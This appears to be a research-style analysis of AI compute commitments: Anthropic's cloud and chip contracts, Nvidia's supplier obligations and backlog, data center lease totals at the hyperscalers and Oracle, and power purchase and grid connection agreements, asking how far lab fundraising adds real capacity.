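The Broadcom rent appears to include the $125.2 billion lease that Broadcom's convertible notes can help pay for. The rent and the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft total $430.6 billion, which Anthropic can't easily avoid paying. If Anthropic uses less of Google's cloud than it promised, it must pay the difference, and CNA reports similar terms with Amazon.

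The SpaceXAI contract is a much weaker commitment than its size suggests. At full delivery, due in December 2026, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month. If it gave notice as soon as each initial period ended, it would leave the contract by the end of June 2027, after paying at most about $22 billion from December onward. But those chips were the quickest to obtain, since much of the capacity was already running. A flexible contract can therefore be a good sign of how much compute a company will have next month without being a good sign of how much it will have in 2029.

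Anthropic pays Nscale only for capacity that Nscale delivers and Anthropic accepts, which protects Anthropic if the site is late. The $44.6 billion is therefore evidence of Anthropic's demand, but not of Nscale's ability to build the capacity on time.

The commitments also depend on customers who have themselves promised to spend very little. *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion in remaining performance obligations (RPO) in June, or 4% of its minimum purchase commitments at the time. Most business customers pay by usage and can cut back with little or no notice, so hundreds of billions of dollars in suppliers' backlogs depend on the expectation that people will keep using Claude.

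### Why the totals range from $518 billion to $901 billion

In September, Reuters reported that Anthropic's commitments totaled at least $518 billion, about 80% of which it couldn't cancel or would owe regardless of use. The figures CNA carried from that draft match this. The obligations to Broadcom, Google, Amazon and Microsoft sum to $413.7 billion. Adding $20 billion for AMD and a maximum of $84.5 billion for xAI gives $518.2 billion, and the first four contracts, which are firmer, make up 80% of it. "At least" is slightly misleading, because the xAI amount was a maximum.

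When Anthropic filed publicly on October 26, it left the total for its computing commitments blank, and journalists calculated their own. Tom's Hardware reached $782 billion to $807 billion by adding up the contracts in the table. MarketWatch and *The New York Times* also arrived at up to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) and The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). These sums mix minimums, maximums and estimates, and they include the full SpaceXAI contract and a TPU deal whose payments depend on delivery.

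Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) reports that a week later Anthropic gave its own total of $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. The total covers agreements running to 2045, while the named contracts all end by 2036, so it must include longer agreements that the journalists' sums left out, most likely leases on buildings.

At the end of June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of minimum purchase commitments and about $321 billion of leases that had not begun. By the October filing, it had signed about $245 billion of new minimums, including leases. These add up to about $832 billion, within a tenth of the company's total. The increase from $807 billion to $895.4 billion therefore mostly reflects a change in what the total counts, not $88 billion of new orders in a week. The later figure of $900.9 billion, in the November 10 filing, uses the same measure as the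 $895.4 billion.

### The raises beside the orders

| Date | Money | Orders |
|---|---|---|
| November 18, 2025 | Up to $15 billion from Nvidia and Microsoft | $30 billion of Microsoft cloud capacity |
| February 12, 2026 | $30 billion Series G | |
| April 2026 | $5 billion from Amazon, and up to $20 billion more on milestones | More than $100 billion of Amazon cloud capacity; a TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom |
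| May 2026 | $65 billion Series H, on May 28 | SpaceX discloses its contract with Anthropic |
| By late October 2026 | $97.5 billion of loans for leased chips | Nscale and Lambda; larger contracts with Microsoft and SpaceXAI |

In two of these cases, the raise and the order were parts of one negotiation, so it makes little sense to ask whether the raise caused the order. Fortune's *Nvidia blows past revenue targets and forecasts continued strong demand* (2025) describes the November deal as an exchange in which Anthropic bought capacity from one of its new investors. The April deal with Amazon followed the same pattern, according to InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

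Google, Amazon and Microsoft account for $252.5 billion of the $265.6 billion in minimum purchases that Anthropic had committed to by June, if the amounts in the draft prospectus applied then. The Google and Amazon terms began in April and May, so the Series H came after nearly all of the increase in commitments. The Series G came before the increase and raised $30 billion, according to AllMind's list, which was more than the $25 billion Anthropic had sought. But Anthropic promised Google and Amazon more than seven times the amount it raised, so expected revenue must have counted for more than the cash from that round.

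Anthropic's commitments did not grow faster after the Series H, though they should have if the round had released a surge of new orders. Counting leases, Anthropic added about $480 billion of commitments in the first half of 2026, or $80 billion a month. From July to the end of October it added between $60 billion and $80 billion a month, depending on whether the estimate uses the new contracts that Tom's Hardware counted or Anthropic's own total. This is weak evidence against a surge, because Anthropic may have signed early in expectation of the round, or found no more capacity for sale afterward. In either case, there was less for the raise itself to change.

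Nvidia's executives told investors in August that venture funding for AI had passed $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of such money on compute. Companies may eventually spend that much, but the largest labs don't do so soon after raising the money. Anthropic raised an estimated $108 billion in that half and spent $8.9 billion on compute, which its revenue more than covered.

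### Nvidia's orders to its own suppliers

Nvidia's supply commitments rose nearly eightfold between October 2025 and October 2026, while its quarterly revenue doubled. Nvidia's *Q3FY26 CFO Commentary* reported commitments of $50.3 billion in October 2025, and its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* reported $95.2 billion in January 2026. The commitments then reached $119 billion in April, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October.

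The last two jumps were both due mainly to memory. The table compares the July schedule, from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, with the October schedule, from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Nvidia's fiscal 2028 is roughly calendar 2027.

| Due in | As of July 2026 | As of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
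| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion |

Nearly all the new money Nvidia has promised its suppliers is due in fiscal 2028. Nvidia's forecasts imply fiscal 2027 revenue of about $424 billion. If revenue then grew 75%, to about $741 billion, with a gross margin of 72% to 73%, the goods it sold in fiscal 2028 would cost it around $204 billion. Nvidia had committed to less than half of that amount in July and about all of it by October, although some of the parts it has ordered will probably go into chips it sells later.

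So the commitments are strong evidence that Nvidia expects its forecast to come true and has committed its own money on that basis, but much weaker evidence of additional chips. Commitments rose by 40% between July and October, while Nvidia raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 only from about 70% to 75%. Part of the difference must be purchases that Nvidia would have made anyway and has now committed to in advance. Another part is higher memory prices, which Nvidia described in August as extreme and expected to get worse in 2027.

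A chip company can also misjudge demand. In fiscal 2026, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on the H20, a chip it had designed for China. The large H20 orders it had hoped for had still not arrived that November because of geopolitics and local competition, according to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's earnings call. Nvidia still owes its suppliers if customers change their plans.

### Order visibility and other order books

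Nvidia doesn't publish a conventional backlog, but Jensen Huang, who led the company until November 2026, gave estimates of future sales. Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) reports that in March he expected at least $1 trillion of revenue from the Blackwell and Vera Rubin chip generations through 2027, after describing $500 billion of orders through 2026 the previous October.

Nvidia's visibility figures are closer to a sales forecast than to an order backlog. Stocktwits' *Nvidia Sees At Least $1T In Revenue Through 2027* (2026) quotes Huang describing the $500 billion as "very high confidence demand and purchase orders", so that figure includes expected demand as well as orders. The increase to $1 trillion also added a year, so it doesn't show that orders for any given year had doubled. An analyst on the August call understood the $1 trillion to cover three years, which would mean that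 Nvidia had delivered a good part of it by then.

Nvidia told investors in August that OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" amount to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, but it didn't say how much of that was existing and how much was planned. Nvidia expects $40 billion of revenue from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin systems, so 12 gigawatts would be worth $480 billion at that rate. It also expects about a quarter of its business in 2027 to come from labs that it supports with its own balance sheet. That quarter would shrink if the labs lost their backers, so it depends on capital raises much more than an order from Amazon or Microsoft does.

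Other sellers' figures measure different things. Broadcom told investors in December 2025 that it had $73 billion of AI orders to deliver over 18 months. That figure is now a year old. The rent on Anthropic's leased TPUs alone is more than twice as large, but it also covers the leasing company's costs, so it doesn't measure Broadcom's current backlog either. CoreWeave reported a backlog of $55.6 billion at the end of September 2025, most of it years of rent rather than undelivered chips. AMD's agreement with Anthropic sets no fixed dollar commitment.

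The dollar value of chip orders is also an unreliable measure of the gigawatts they represent. Nvidia puts its revenue from one gigawatt at $18 billion for its older Hopper chips, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. A $100 billion order therefore buys 4 gigawatts of Blackwell or 2.5 gigawatts of Vera Rubin. If every customer switched from Blackwell to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's data center revenue could rise 60% with no increase in the gigawatts sold, though each gigawatt would do far more computing.

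### How long a buyer has to wait

A backlog becomes more useful with the rate of delivery beside it:

waiting time = backlog ÷ shipments per quarter

If a chip company has $300 billion in unfilled orders and ships $100 billion a quarter, a new customer waits three quarters. If newly funded labs order another $60 billion and output stays the same, the wait rises to 3.6 quarters, about eight weeks longer.

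Growing output shortens the queue. If shipments start at $100 billion and rise 20% each quarter, the company clears a $300 billion backlog in about 2.6 quarters and a $360 billion backlog in about three. Nvidia's data center revenue grew at a similar rate in the quarter to October, rising 21% to $107.6 billion. The extra $60 billion in orders still adds more than five weeks, unless those orders cause the growth in output.

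Nvidia's forecasts allow a rough estimate of the real queue. In August it said that customers' forecasts pointed to 100% growth in fiscal 2028. With enough supply for only 75% growth, it would sell about $741 billion of goods to customers who wanted $847 billion. The unmet $106 billion would take about seven weeks to ship at that year's average rate, so the wait would lengthen by that much over the year. The true figure could easily be lower, because buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough.

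The formula can also overstate the wait, because many customers don't want their whole order at once. Amazon's agreement for 2 million more Nvidia GPUs is scheduled to run until mid-2028 because Amazon has to build the data centers to hold them. Dividing the whole order by one quarter's shipments would count planned deliveries as delays.

### From packaging to memory

TSMC etches the processors onto silicon wafers. Memory makers stack thin memory chips to make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which can feed data to a processor much faster than ordinary memory. Advanced packaging joins the two by placing a processor and several HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring. A packaging company then mounts the result on a substrate, the small board that connects it to the rest of the server. A shortage of any of these parts delays assembly, even when the others are available.

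In 2025 advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) were the main limits on how many accelerators the industry could make. Executives on Nvidia's November 2025 call discussed memory, fabrication, power and financing as constraints. Until then, Nvidia's supply commitments had mostly covered wafers, packaging and HBM, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026).

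By late 2026 memory seems to be the tightest chip input. Most of Nvidia's new commitments are for memory, and the company blames memory for the fall in its profit margin. But when an analyst asked Huang in August to rank the constraints, he declined, saying that "our entire supply chain is challenged". Packaging hasn't become plentiful either. In November Nvidia announced new partnerships with SPIL for packaging and with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and Kinsus for substrates. A company wouldn't usually add so many suppliers for parts it could easily get from its existing ones.

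Late buyers will find little memory left to bid for. Micron's chief executive said in September that customers had already contracted for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead* (2026). A lab that raised $30 billion now and wanted chips made in 2027 would mostly need another buyer to give up supply. That buyer might be outside AI. Nvidia reported slower sales of consumer PC products in the quarter to July because memory and computers had become more expensive, so some of the memory going into data centers would probably otherwise have gone into PCs. This shift speeds up the AI buildout even if total memory production doesn't increase.

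Longer commitments are more likely to add supply. NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Nvidia's agreements with suppliers now run to the end of the decade. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, has said that Nvidia might prepay suppliers or help them financially so that they expand sooner. This is the most direct way for money to increase the number of chips, but most of the effect will come from about 2028 onward.

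Nvidia doesn't need a lab's capital raise to make such payments to suppliers. It returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in the quarter to October, which it could have offered to suppliers instead. Nvidia is turning customers away, so it would have good reason to pay suppliers if they could turn cash into chips quickly. A lab's money is more likely to help by making Nvidia confident that someone will buy the chips in 2028.

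### Did the money raise prices or output?

If new money mostly bids up the price of existing capacity, rents should rise well above the cost of providing it. According to 22V Research (2026), recent contracts for Vera Rubin capacity at Nscale and Lambda are priced at about $16 million per megawatt a year. Lambda's six-year contract with Anthropic works out to almost the same price. Nvidia expects 4.25 gigawatts of capacity in Ohio to support about 1.5 million GPUs. At that density, $16 million per megawatt a year is about $5.20 per GPU-hour.

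Most of the gap between this rent and Epoch AI's estimated annual cost of $8.5 million per megawatt reflects more expensive and more powerful equipment. Epoch AI priced a site with older GB200 servers, at $38 billion per gigawatt, while Huang told investors that a gigawatt of data center now costs about $60 billion. Scaling Epoch AI's annual estimate by the same proportion gives about $13.4 million per megawatt. The rent is roughly a fifth above that, and some of the difference must pay for the neoclouds' expensive borrowing, so the landlord's scarcity premium is fairly small.

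Huang also repeated a claim that data centers now earn back their capital in under a year. A company that rents out the machines for $16 million a year per megawatt would need almost four years to recover a capital cost of $60 million per megawatt, not counting running costs. The claim might hold for a lab that sells tokens at a high margin.

Tight supply is more evident in contracts for immediate use, such as Anthropic's expensive short-term purchases in the third quarter. The company's large cloud suppliers have also been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wants, which pushes it toward more expensive sellers, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026).

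Memory makers, further up the supply chain, seem to have captured much of the price increase. Nvidia kept its promised prices on existing orders while its own costs rose, and it expects its gross margin to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in the quarter to January. That would raise its cost per dollar of sales by about 13%, although the switch to a new product may explain part of the increase. Nvidia plans to charge more in fiscal 2028, so some of the 75% revenue growth it forecasts for that year will come from higher prices rather than additional computing capacity.

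Output has still grown very fast. Nvidia's data center revenue rose 110% in a year with almost no change in its gross margin, so higher prices for the same goods probably explain only a small part of the increase. But suppliers had started the expansions behind that growth well before the 2026 raises. For chips due in 2026 and most of 2027, a supply elasticity well below 1 still seems the better guess, so most of any additional spending would go into higher prices. Supply for later delivery should respond more, if there are data centers ready to house the chips. Huang said in August that buyers now often have to secure land, power and a finished building two or three years ahead. Some labs will therefore have to commit to a site before they know which chips will fill it.

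## Data center leases

Hyperscalers now rent more data center capacity than they own. Between 2025 and 2026, their leased capacity grew from 37 to 52 gigawatts and their owned capacity from 30 to 39, according to figures from the research firm DatacenterHawk in InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). A developer can borrow against a signed lease and start building, so leasing is one of the few ways a lab's promise to pay could make construction start sooner.

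### From a letter of intent to a working building

A lease usually starts as a letter of intent, in which a tenant and a developer set out the proposed size, rent and opening date. Either side can normally withdraw at this stage. Signing the lease binds them both, sometimes subject to conditions. The lease then counts as "not yet commenced" until the landlord hands over a finished hall with working cooling and power. Sean (2026) explains in *Leases Not Yet Commenced* that rent starts only after that handover.

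| Stage | What the tenant has | Where it appears in the tenant's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | An outline it can usually drop | Nowhere |
| Signed | A binding contract, sometimes with conditions | In a footnote to the next quarterly report |
| Not yet commenced | The same contract, while the building goes up | In a footnote, as the sum of future rent |
| Commenced | A usable building and rent to pay | On the balance sheet, as a liability |

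Under US accounting rules, a company records the lease liability when the landlord hands over the data center, because the landlord has provided nothing before then. David Gonzales, an analyst at the ratings agency Moody's, said that the companies aren't dodging a liability and "have not yet received the services to trigger" it (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk*). The companies still have to disclose the payments, because they have already promised to make them.

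Companies also report rent differently in the footnote and on the balance sheet. A lease at $100 million a year for 15 years adds $1.5 billion to the footnote. When the lease starts, the tenant records the present value of those payments, about $970 million at 6% interest. Adding the footnote total to a company's debt therefore overstates what the company owes.

### Why the same building can count for $12 billion or $52 billion

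The footnote total is the product of three things:

lease total = megawatts × yearly rent per megawatt × years of the lease

Meta has signed four-year leases worth $12.3 billion for a campus that opens in 2029, and it can extend them to as many as 20 years. Oracle's leases typically run for 15 to 19 years. If Meta had signed for 17 years at the same yearly rent, these leases would be worth $52 billion.

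Short terms suit the tenant because the chips in a data center wear out or become outdated in four to six years. A company has to count a renewal period only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which means a probability above roughly 70%, according to Moody's *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk* (2026). Meta's landlord wanted more security than four years of rent, so Meta also guaranteed the value of the buildings, starting at about $28 billion and declining over time. Meta could therefore owe far more than the $12.3 billion in its lease total, whether it stays or leaves.

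North American data center lease rates have risen 60% since 2020, according to research by the property firm JLL reported in *Texas Poised to Overtake Virginia as America’s Data Center Development Capital* (Pascus, 2026). The same sum now rents about 38% fewer megawatts than in 2020.

The companies don't disclose enough to correct for all this. Microsoft gives no locations, landlords or megawatts for its future leases, according to BTW Media (2026). Some of these leases are conditional, but Microsoft doesn't say how many. It also decided to spread the cost of its data centers over 25 years instead of 15. A lease of a given length now covers a smaller part of a building's life, so fewer leases count as capital spending. As a result, Microsoft's 2026 capital spending forecast fell from roughly $190 billion to $175 billion, though its building plans didn't change.

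### From $71 billion to $1.3 trillion

Moody's counted $71 billion of leases not yet commenced at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at the end of 2022. By the end of 2025, they had $662 billion. In March 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Meta Fuel $700 Billion Boom in Data Center Leases* (2026) put the total above $700 billion for a wider group of companies. *Microsoft and Meta Commit to $50bn in New Data Center Leases* (Oladimeji, 2026) reports that this group includes the neocloud CoreWeave.

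In July, *Meta未来数据中心租赁承诺增至2790亿美元 环比增长53%* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, put total lease commitments at more than $850 billion. That figure was probably already out of date, because Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone had $868 billion in their next filings. A week later, *AI data-centre race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) reported a Reuters total of $1.09 trillion from the new filings of the original five companies. Sean's total from the latest filings is $1.304 trillion.

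| When | Total | Who counted | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2022 | $71 billion | Moody's | Five |
| End of 2023 | $152 billion | Moody's | Five |
| End of 2024 | $231 billion | Moody's | Five |
| End of 2025 | $662 billion | Moody's | Five |
| March 2026 | Over $700 billion | Bloomberg | The five, CoreWeave and possibly others |
| July 2026 | Over $850 billion | Reported by 金融界 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and others |
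| August 2026 | $1.09 trillion | Reuters | Five |
| November 2026 | $1.30 trillion | Sean | Five |

Some much larger totals include commitments other than leases. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet obligations at seven companies, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. Only a little over $1 trillion of that was for leases that hadn't started, and the rest was for purchase contracts and guarantees. The European Central Bank counted $4.5 trillion at a group of companies that includes Anthropic, according to Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt*.

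HeadTopics' *Tech Giants Face $3.2 Trillion Off-Balance-Sheet Debt for AI Data Centers* (2026) gives the latest figures for every company except Microsoft. Subtracting them from Sean's total leaves about $365 billion for Microsoft. Oracle's quarters end a month before the others'.

| Company | End of 2025 | Mid-2026 | Latest filing | Share of growth since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $104 billion | $279 billion | $356 billion | 39% |
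| Microsoft | $155 billion | $329 billion | $365 billion | 33% |
| Amazon and Alphabet | $155 billion | $222 billion | $295 billion | 22% |
| Oracle | $248 billion | $260 billion | $288 billion | 6% |

Amazon's part is the hardest to interpret because it includes warehouses, offices and aircraft. Even so, the table shows that Meta, which runs its own lab, accounted for the most growth in 2026, while Oracle, the company most closely linked to a lab's contract, accounted for very little.

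Leasing has probably grown faster in dollars than in gigawatts. Moody's put the five companies' total lease payments, including those on leases already running, at $969 billion at the end of 2025. If the amount for running leases stayed level, the total has since grown by about 66%, while DatacenterHawk's figure for hyperscalers' leased power grew by 41%. Higher rents or longer terms would produce such a gap, though the two figures don't cover exactly the same companies or leases.

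### OpenAI's contract and Oracle's leases

Oracle's growth came earlier, in the autumn of 2025, and mostly from OpenAI, which agreed to buy $300 billion of computing. At the end of August 2025, Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO) stood at $455 billion, up 359% in a year, according to S&P Global's *Oracle bets big on cloud growth as AI demand accelerates* (2025). RPO rose by only $68 billion in the next quarter, so the August figure must already have included most of the OpenAI contract, which would account for up to 84% of the year's increase.

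Oracle then had to find data centers. The investment bank TD Cowen estimated that hyperscalers leased 7.4 gigawatts in the US in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI помогли поставить новый рекорд на рынке ЦОД США* (2025). Oracle leased 5.4 gigawatts of that, mainly for OpenAI. Google was next with 600 megawatts, and Anthropic leased 528 megawatts directly. Without Oracle, the total would have been 2 gigawatts, the same as in the previous quarter.

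The leases soon appeared in Oracle's accounts, where lease commitments rose from $100 billion to $248 billion in one quarter, according to CreditSights' *Oracle Lease Commits*. Spread over 5.4 gigawatts and 17 years, the extra $148 billion is $27 million per megawatt, or $1.6 million per megawatt per year. That is a plausible rent, at about 13% of what Epoch AI estimates the building, land and utility works cost. The comparison is approximate because TD Cowen's quarter ended in September and Oracle's in November.

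| Date | OpenAI's raises | Oracle's RPO | Oracle's leases not yet commenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $40 billion | | |
| August 31, 2025 | | $455 billion | $100 billion |
| November 30, 2025 | | $523 billion | $248 billion |
| February 28, 2026 | First $110 billion of its round announced | $553 billion | $261 billion |
| March 31, 2026 | Round closes at $122 billion | | |
| May 31, 2026 | | $638 billion | $260 billion |
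| August 31, 2026 | | $664 billion | $288 billion |

OpenAI's $40 billion round came before the leases, and its $122 billion round came after. The earlier round may have helped convince Oracle that OpenAI was a serious customer, but it was only 13% of the contract's value. Oracle was mostly betting on OpenAI's revenue and future fundraising. The landlords didn't need to assess OpenAI because their tenant was Oracle.

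If the $122 billion had triggered a new wave of leasing, Oracle's total should have risen that spring. It stayed flat. A flat total can still conceal some new leases, because leases drop out when they commence:

leases signed = change in the total + leases that commenced

Oracle (2026) reported delivering 850 megawatts between June and August, almost three times as much as in the previous quarter. If Oracle leased all of the space delivered in both quarters, then at $27 million per megawatt, leases worth about $8 billion would have commenced in the spring and $23 billion in the summer. It would also have signed about $7 billion of new leases in the spring and $51 billion in the summer.

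OpenAI's raise could have contributed to the summer leases. But Oracle also has contracts with Nvidia, Meta, AMD and SpaceX's AI business, according to Primary Ignition's *Oracle Cloud Revenue Growth Hits 30% as $664B Backlog Mounts* (2026). Any of these companies might have needed the space.

The raise led to few new leases. It more likely mattered because it let OpenAI keep paying for what it had already ordered. If OpenAI had failed to raise the money, Oracle might have stopped equipping buildings or tried to get out of some leases, which would have delayed capacity.

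### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss, because it would still owe rent to the landlords. According to Murugaboopathy, Oracle has warned that its leases may not match its customers' contracts in length, price or renewal terms, and that customers might be unable to fulfill those contracts.

Oracle's data center leases run much longer than its customer contracts. In November 2025, Oracle expected to earn about three-quarters of its remaining performance obligations (RPO) within five years, according to its *Form 10-Q*. That left roughly $131 billion of contracted revenue after late 2030. The leases it had signed by November 2025 average about $14.6 billion a year, and if they start on average in early 2027, close to $200 billion of rent will still be due after late 2030. Oracle needs renewals or new customers to cover even the rent.

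Oracle has little room for error. It has about $125 billion of debt, and in July 2026 S&P Global Ratings cut its credit rating to one notch above speculative grade, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Reports $288 Billion in Future Lease Commitments Amid Cash Flow Gap* (2026). Its leases would cost about $17 billion a year once they had all started, nearly a fifth of the revenue it expects this fiscal year.

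Customers carry some of the risk on the chips. Oracle (2026) reported in June that hardware customers prepay for or supply themselves accounts for $75 billion of its large AI contracts. This reduces what Oracle has to borrow and what it would lose on unused servers, but it still owes rent on the data centers it leases.

If Oracle stopped paying as well, the loss would reach the landlords and then their lenders. The Federal Reserve notes that insurers, bond funds and private credit funds may hold the riskier parts of the debt. A landlord could probably find another tenant quickly at the moment, but that would be much harder in a slump bad enough to bankrupt OpenAI.

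OpenAI's Ohio campus has a different arrangement, in which Nvidia guarantees the value of the buildings. According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a landlord can sell a building with its lease but keep the right to any payment from Nvidia. If OpenAI then defaulted, Nvidia would pay the previous owner, and the new owner would have a building without a paying tenant. Anyone lending to the buyer should therefore check who holds the guarantee.

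### Leases that don't depend on a lab's fundraising

Meta can sign data center leases without money from an AI lab. Meta (2026) reported $32.8 billion in operating cash flow for the third quarter of 2026 and $82.5 billion in cash and securities. Even if its new leases averaged only ten years, they would cost about $36 billion a year, or 27% of operating cash flow at the third-quarter rate. But Meta also has to buy the chips, and its capital spending already slightly exceeds its operating cash flow.

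Microsoft had $18.6 billion left after capital spending in the same quarter, while Alphabet was $9.1 billion short, according to *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* (Martin, 2026). But Meta and Alphabet have large, profitable businesses to borrow against, which matters more to landlords than one quarter's cash.

Some hyperscaler leases serve AI labs. OpenAI has committed to spend another $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud, according to VectorShift, and Anthropic has large contracts with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Microsoft's future leases rose from $196.6 billion to $329.1 billion between March and June 2026, according to *微软第四财季新增数据中心租约超1300亿美元，AI算力扩张加速* (钟, 2026). Anthropic's $65 billion round came in the same quarter, but this is weak evidence of a link, because Microsoft's cloud sales were growing by more than 40% a year and it could have signed the leases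 without Anthropic's new funding.

### How much a raise could explain

A rough estimate starts with the share of leases that serve OpenAI or Anthropic. Oracle's contract with OpenAI equals 45% of its current RPO and up to 84% of its RPO growth in the year to August 2025. Applying those percentages to Oracle's leases gives $130 billion to $243 billion. Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet publish no comparable figures, so the estimate uses a guess of 10% to 40%, which gives $66 billion to $264 billion. Meta's share is close to zero.

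Together these leases total $196 billion to $507 billion, or 15% to 39% of the $1.3 trillion. If none of them would exist without the labs' raises, the raises account for at most about two-fifths of the $1.3 trillion.

The real share is probably much smaller, because customers' payments are supposed to cover most of the bill. OpenAI has raised about $169 billion since late 2024 and expects to spend $750 billion on computing through 2030. If investors' money pays for about a fifth of the labs' computing, it accounts for $40 billion to $100 billion of the leases, or 3% to 8%, and no single round could account for all of that.

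This calculation leaves out the effect of a raise on confidence. A cloud company may sign a 15-year lease only because a lab looks well funded, even if the lab never spends the money on rent. The calculation also leaves out the labs' own leases. In June, Anthropic alone had about $321 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for equipment as well as buildings. A larger share of those could depend on its fundraising.

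### When tenants pull out

If a lab's lease adds capacity, then dropping one should remove capacity, unless another tenant takes the space.

Microsoft and Amazon postponed or canceled data center projects in early 2025, and both said this wasn't a sign of a wider problem. Microsoft then paused new leasing for most of the year, according to 中财网's *微软AI需求持续强劲 数据中心租赁承诺激增至3290亿* (2026). It had plenty of cash, so it must have paused for another reason. The pause looks like a mistake in hindsight, since Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said later in 2025 that the company had been short of space and power, not chips (CRN, *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*).

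The industry probably lost little capacity when Microsoft gave up data center space. US vacancy was 1% at the end of 2025, and tenants had already claimed 92% of the space under construction, according to JLL. Little of the space Microsoft gave up can have stood empty for long. Oracle was looking for several gigawatts by the summer, and competitors may have taken Microsoft's place. Plans for sites where construction hadn't started are harder to track, and some may only have been delayed.

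By March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI had decided not to expand their campus in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft and Meta were reportedly in talks for space there, according to Particle News' *Microsoft and Meta add nearly 50 billion each*. In October, the developer Crusoe started construction of 450 megawatts on the campus for Microsoft, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026). Microsoft very likely took the space that Oracle turned down. If Oracle would have started building in the spring, the switch delayed construction by about half a year.

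OpenAI was also closing its $122 billion round, its largest, at about the time the expansion fell through, so even a lab with record funding can evidently turn down a site.

The Stargate partners also halted planned data centers in the UK and Norway, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). These projects are the most likely to result in lost capacity, at least for a while, because a planned data center without a tenant is hard to finance. The Norwegian site is more likely to find a replacement tenant, since Nordic countries account for 49% of European leasing so far in 2026, while the combined share of Frankfurt, London, Amsterdam, Paris and Dublin has fallen to 23%.

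| Withdrawal | Who wanted or took the space | Effect on total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's projects, early 2025 | Probably other cloud companies | Small, with some possible delay |
| Abilene expansion, early 2026 | Microsoft and Meta sought it; Microsoft is building there | Changed hands, perhaps with a delay |
| Stargate UK and Norway | Unclear | Probably delayed or lost |

Similarly, if several tenants want a building that is already under construction, a newly funded lab's lease mostly affects who gets it. Some developers wait until construction is nearly finished to sign a tenant because they expect a higher rent by then, according to Curt Holcomb of JLL. In Asia, neoclouds are paying more than hyperscalers to get capacity sooner, according to TechRadar's *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (2026).

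A lease adds more to the total supply of data center capacity when the developer can't borrow without it, as at the sites where Google backed Fluidstack's rent. A lab therefore increases supply more by signing a lease early than by bidding high for a nearly finished data hall.

Even signing a lease early doesn't guarantee that construction will start soon. Tenants in North America leased a record 13.5 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, according to DatacenterHawk, but developers in the US started construction on only 8.4 gigawatts, 28% less than in the previous quarter. Starts recovered in October, and some of the new leases were probably for buildings already under construction, so one quarter's gap may mean little. Many of the leases, though, are in places that had few data centers a few years ago, such as West Texas. Holcomb says tenants go there for the electricity.

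## Power purchase agreements and grid connections

Companies announce many kinds of power deals in gigawatts, but some of these deals deliver no electricity to a data center. A data center in West Texas or New Mexico still needs a power line or a generator to supply its racks.

### What each agreement delivers

A power purchase agreement (PPA) is a long-term contract to buy electricity from a particular generator. Many PPAs are purely financial. The generator sells its power to the grid, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the price they agreed:

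payment to the generator = (agreed price − market price) × megawatt-hours

If the agreed price is $60 per megawatt-hour and the market price is $45, the buyer pays the generator $15 for each megawatt-hour. If the market price rises to $70, the generator pays the buyer $10. A PPA can help a generator borrow to build a new plant, much as a lease helps a site developer. The plant may be hundreds of miles from the data center, which still gets its electricity from the local utility and needs its own grid connection.

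A utility service agreement commits the local utility to supply a site and the customer to pay for the supply. Before signing one, a developer usually files a connection request, asking the utility and the grid operator to study whether the lines can carry the extra load. The connection agreement that follows sets out who builds and pays for new lines and substations. With on-site generation, the developer makes some or all of the power itself.

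| Agreement | Does it bring electricity to the site? | Cost of walking away |
|---|---|---|
| PPA | Usually not | Typically compensation for the generator's lost income |
| Utility service agreement | Yes, once the connection is ready | Often minimum bills or an exit fee |
| Connection request | No | Study fees, at least $100,000 in Texas |
| Signed connection agreement | Only after the utility finishes the lines | In Texas, $50,000 per megawatt under a proposed rule, plus construction costs already paid |
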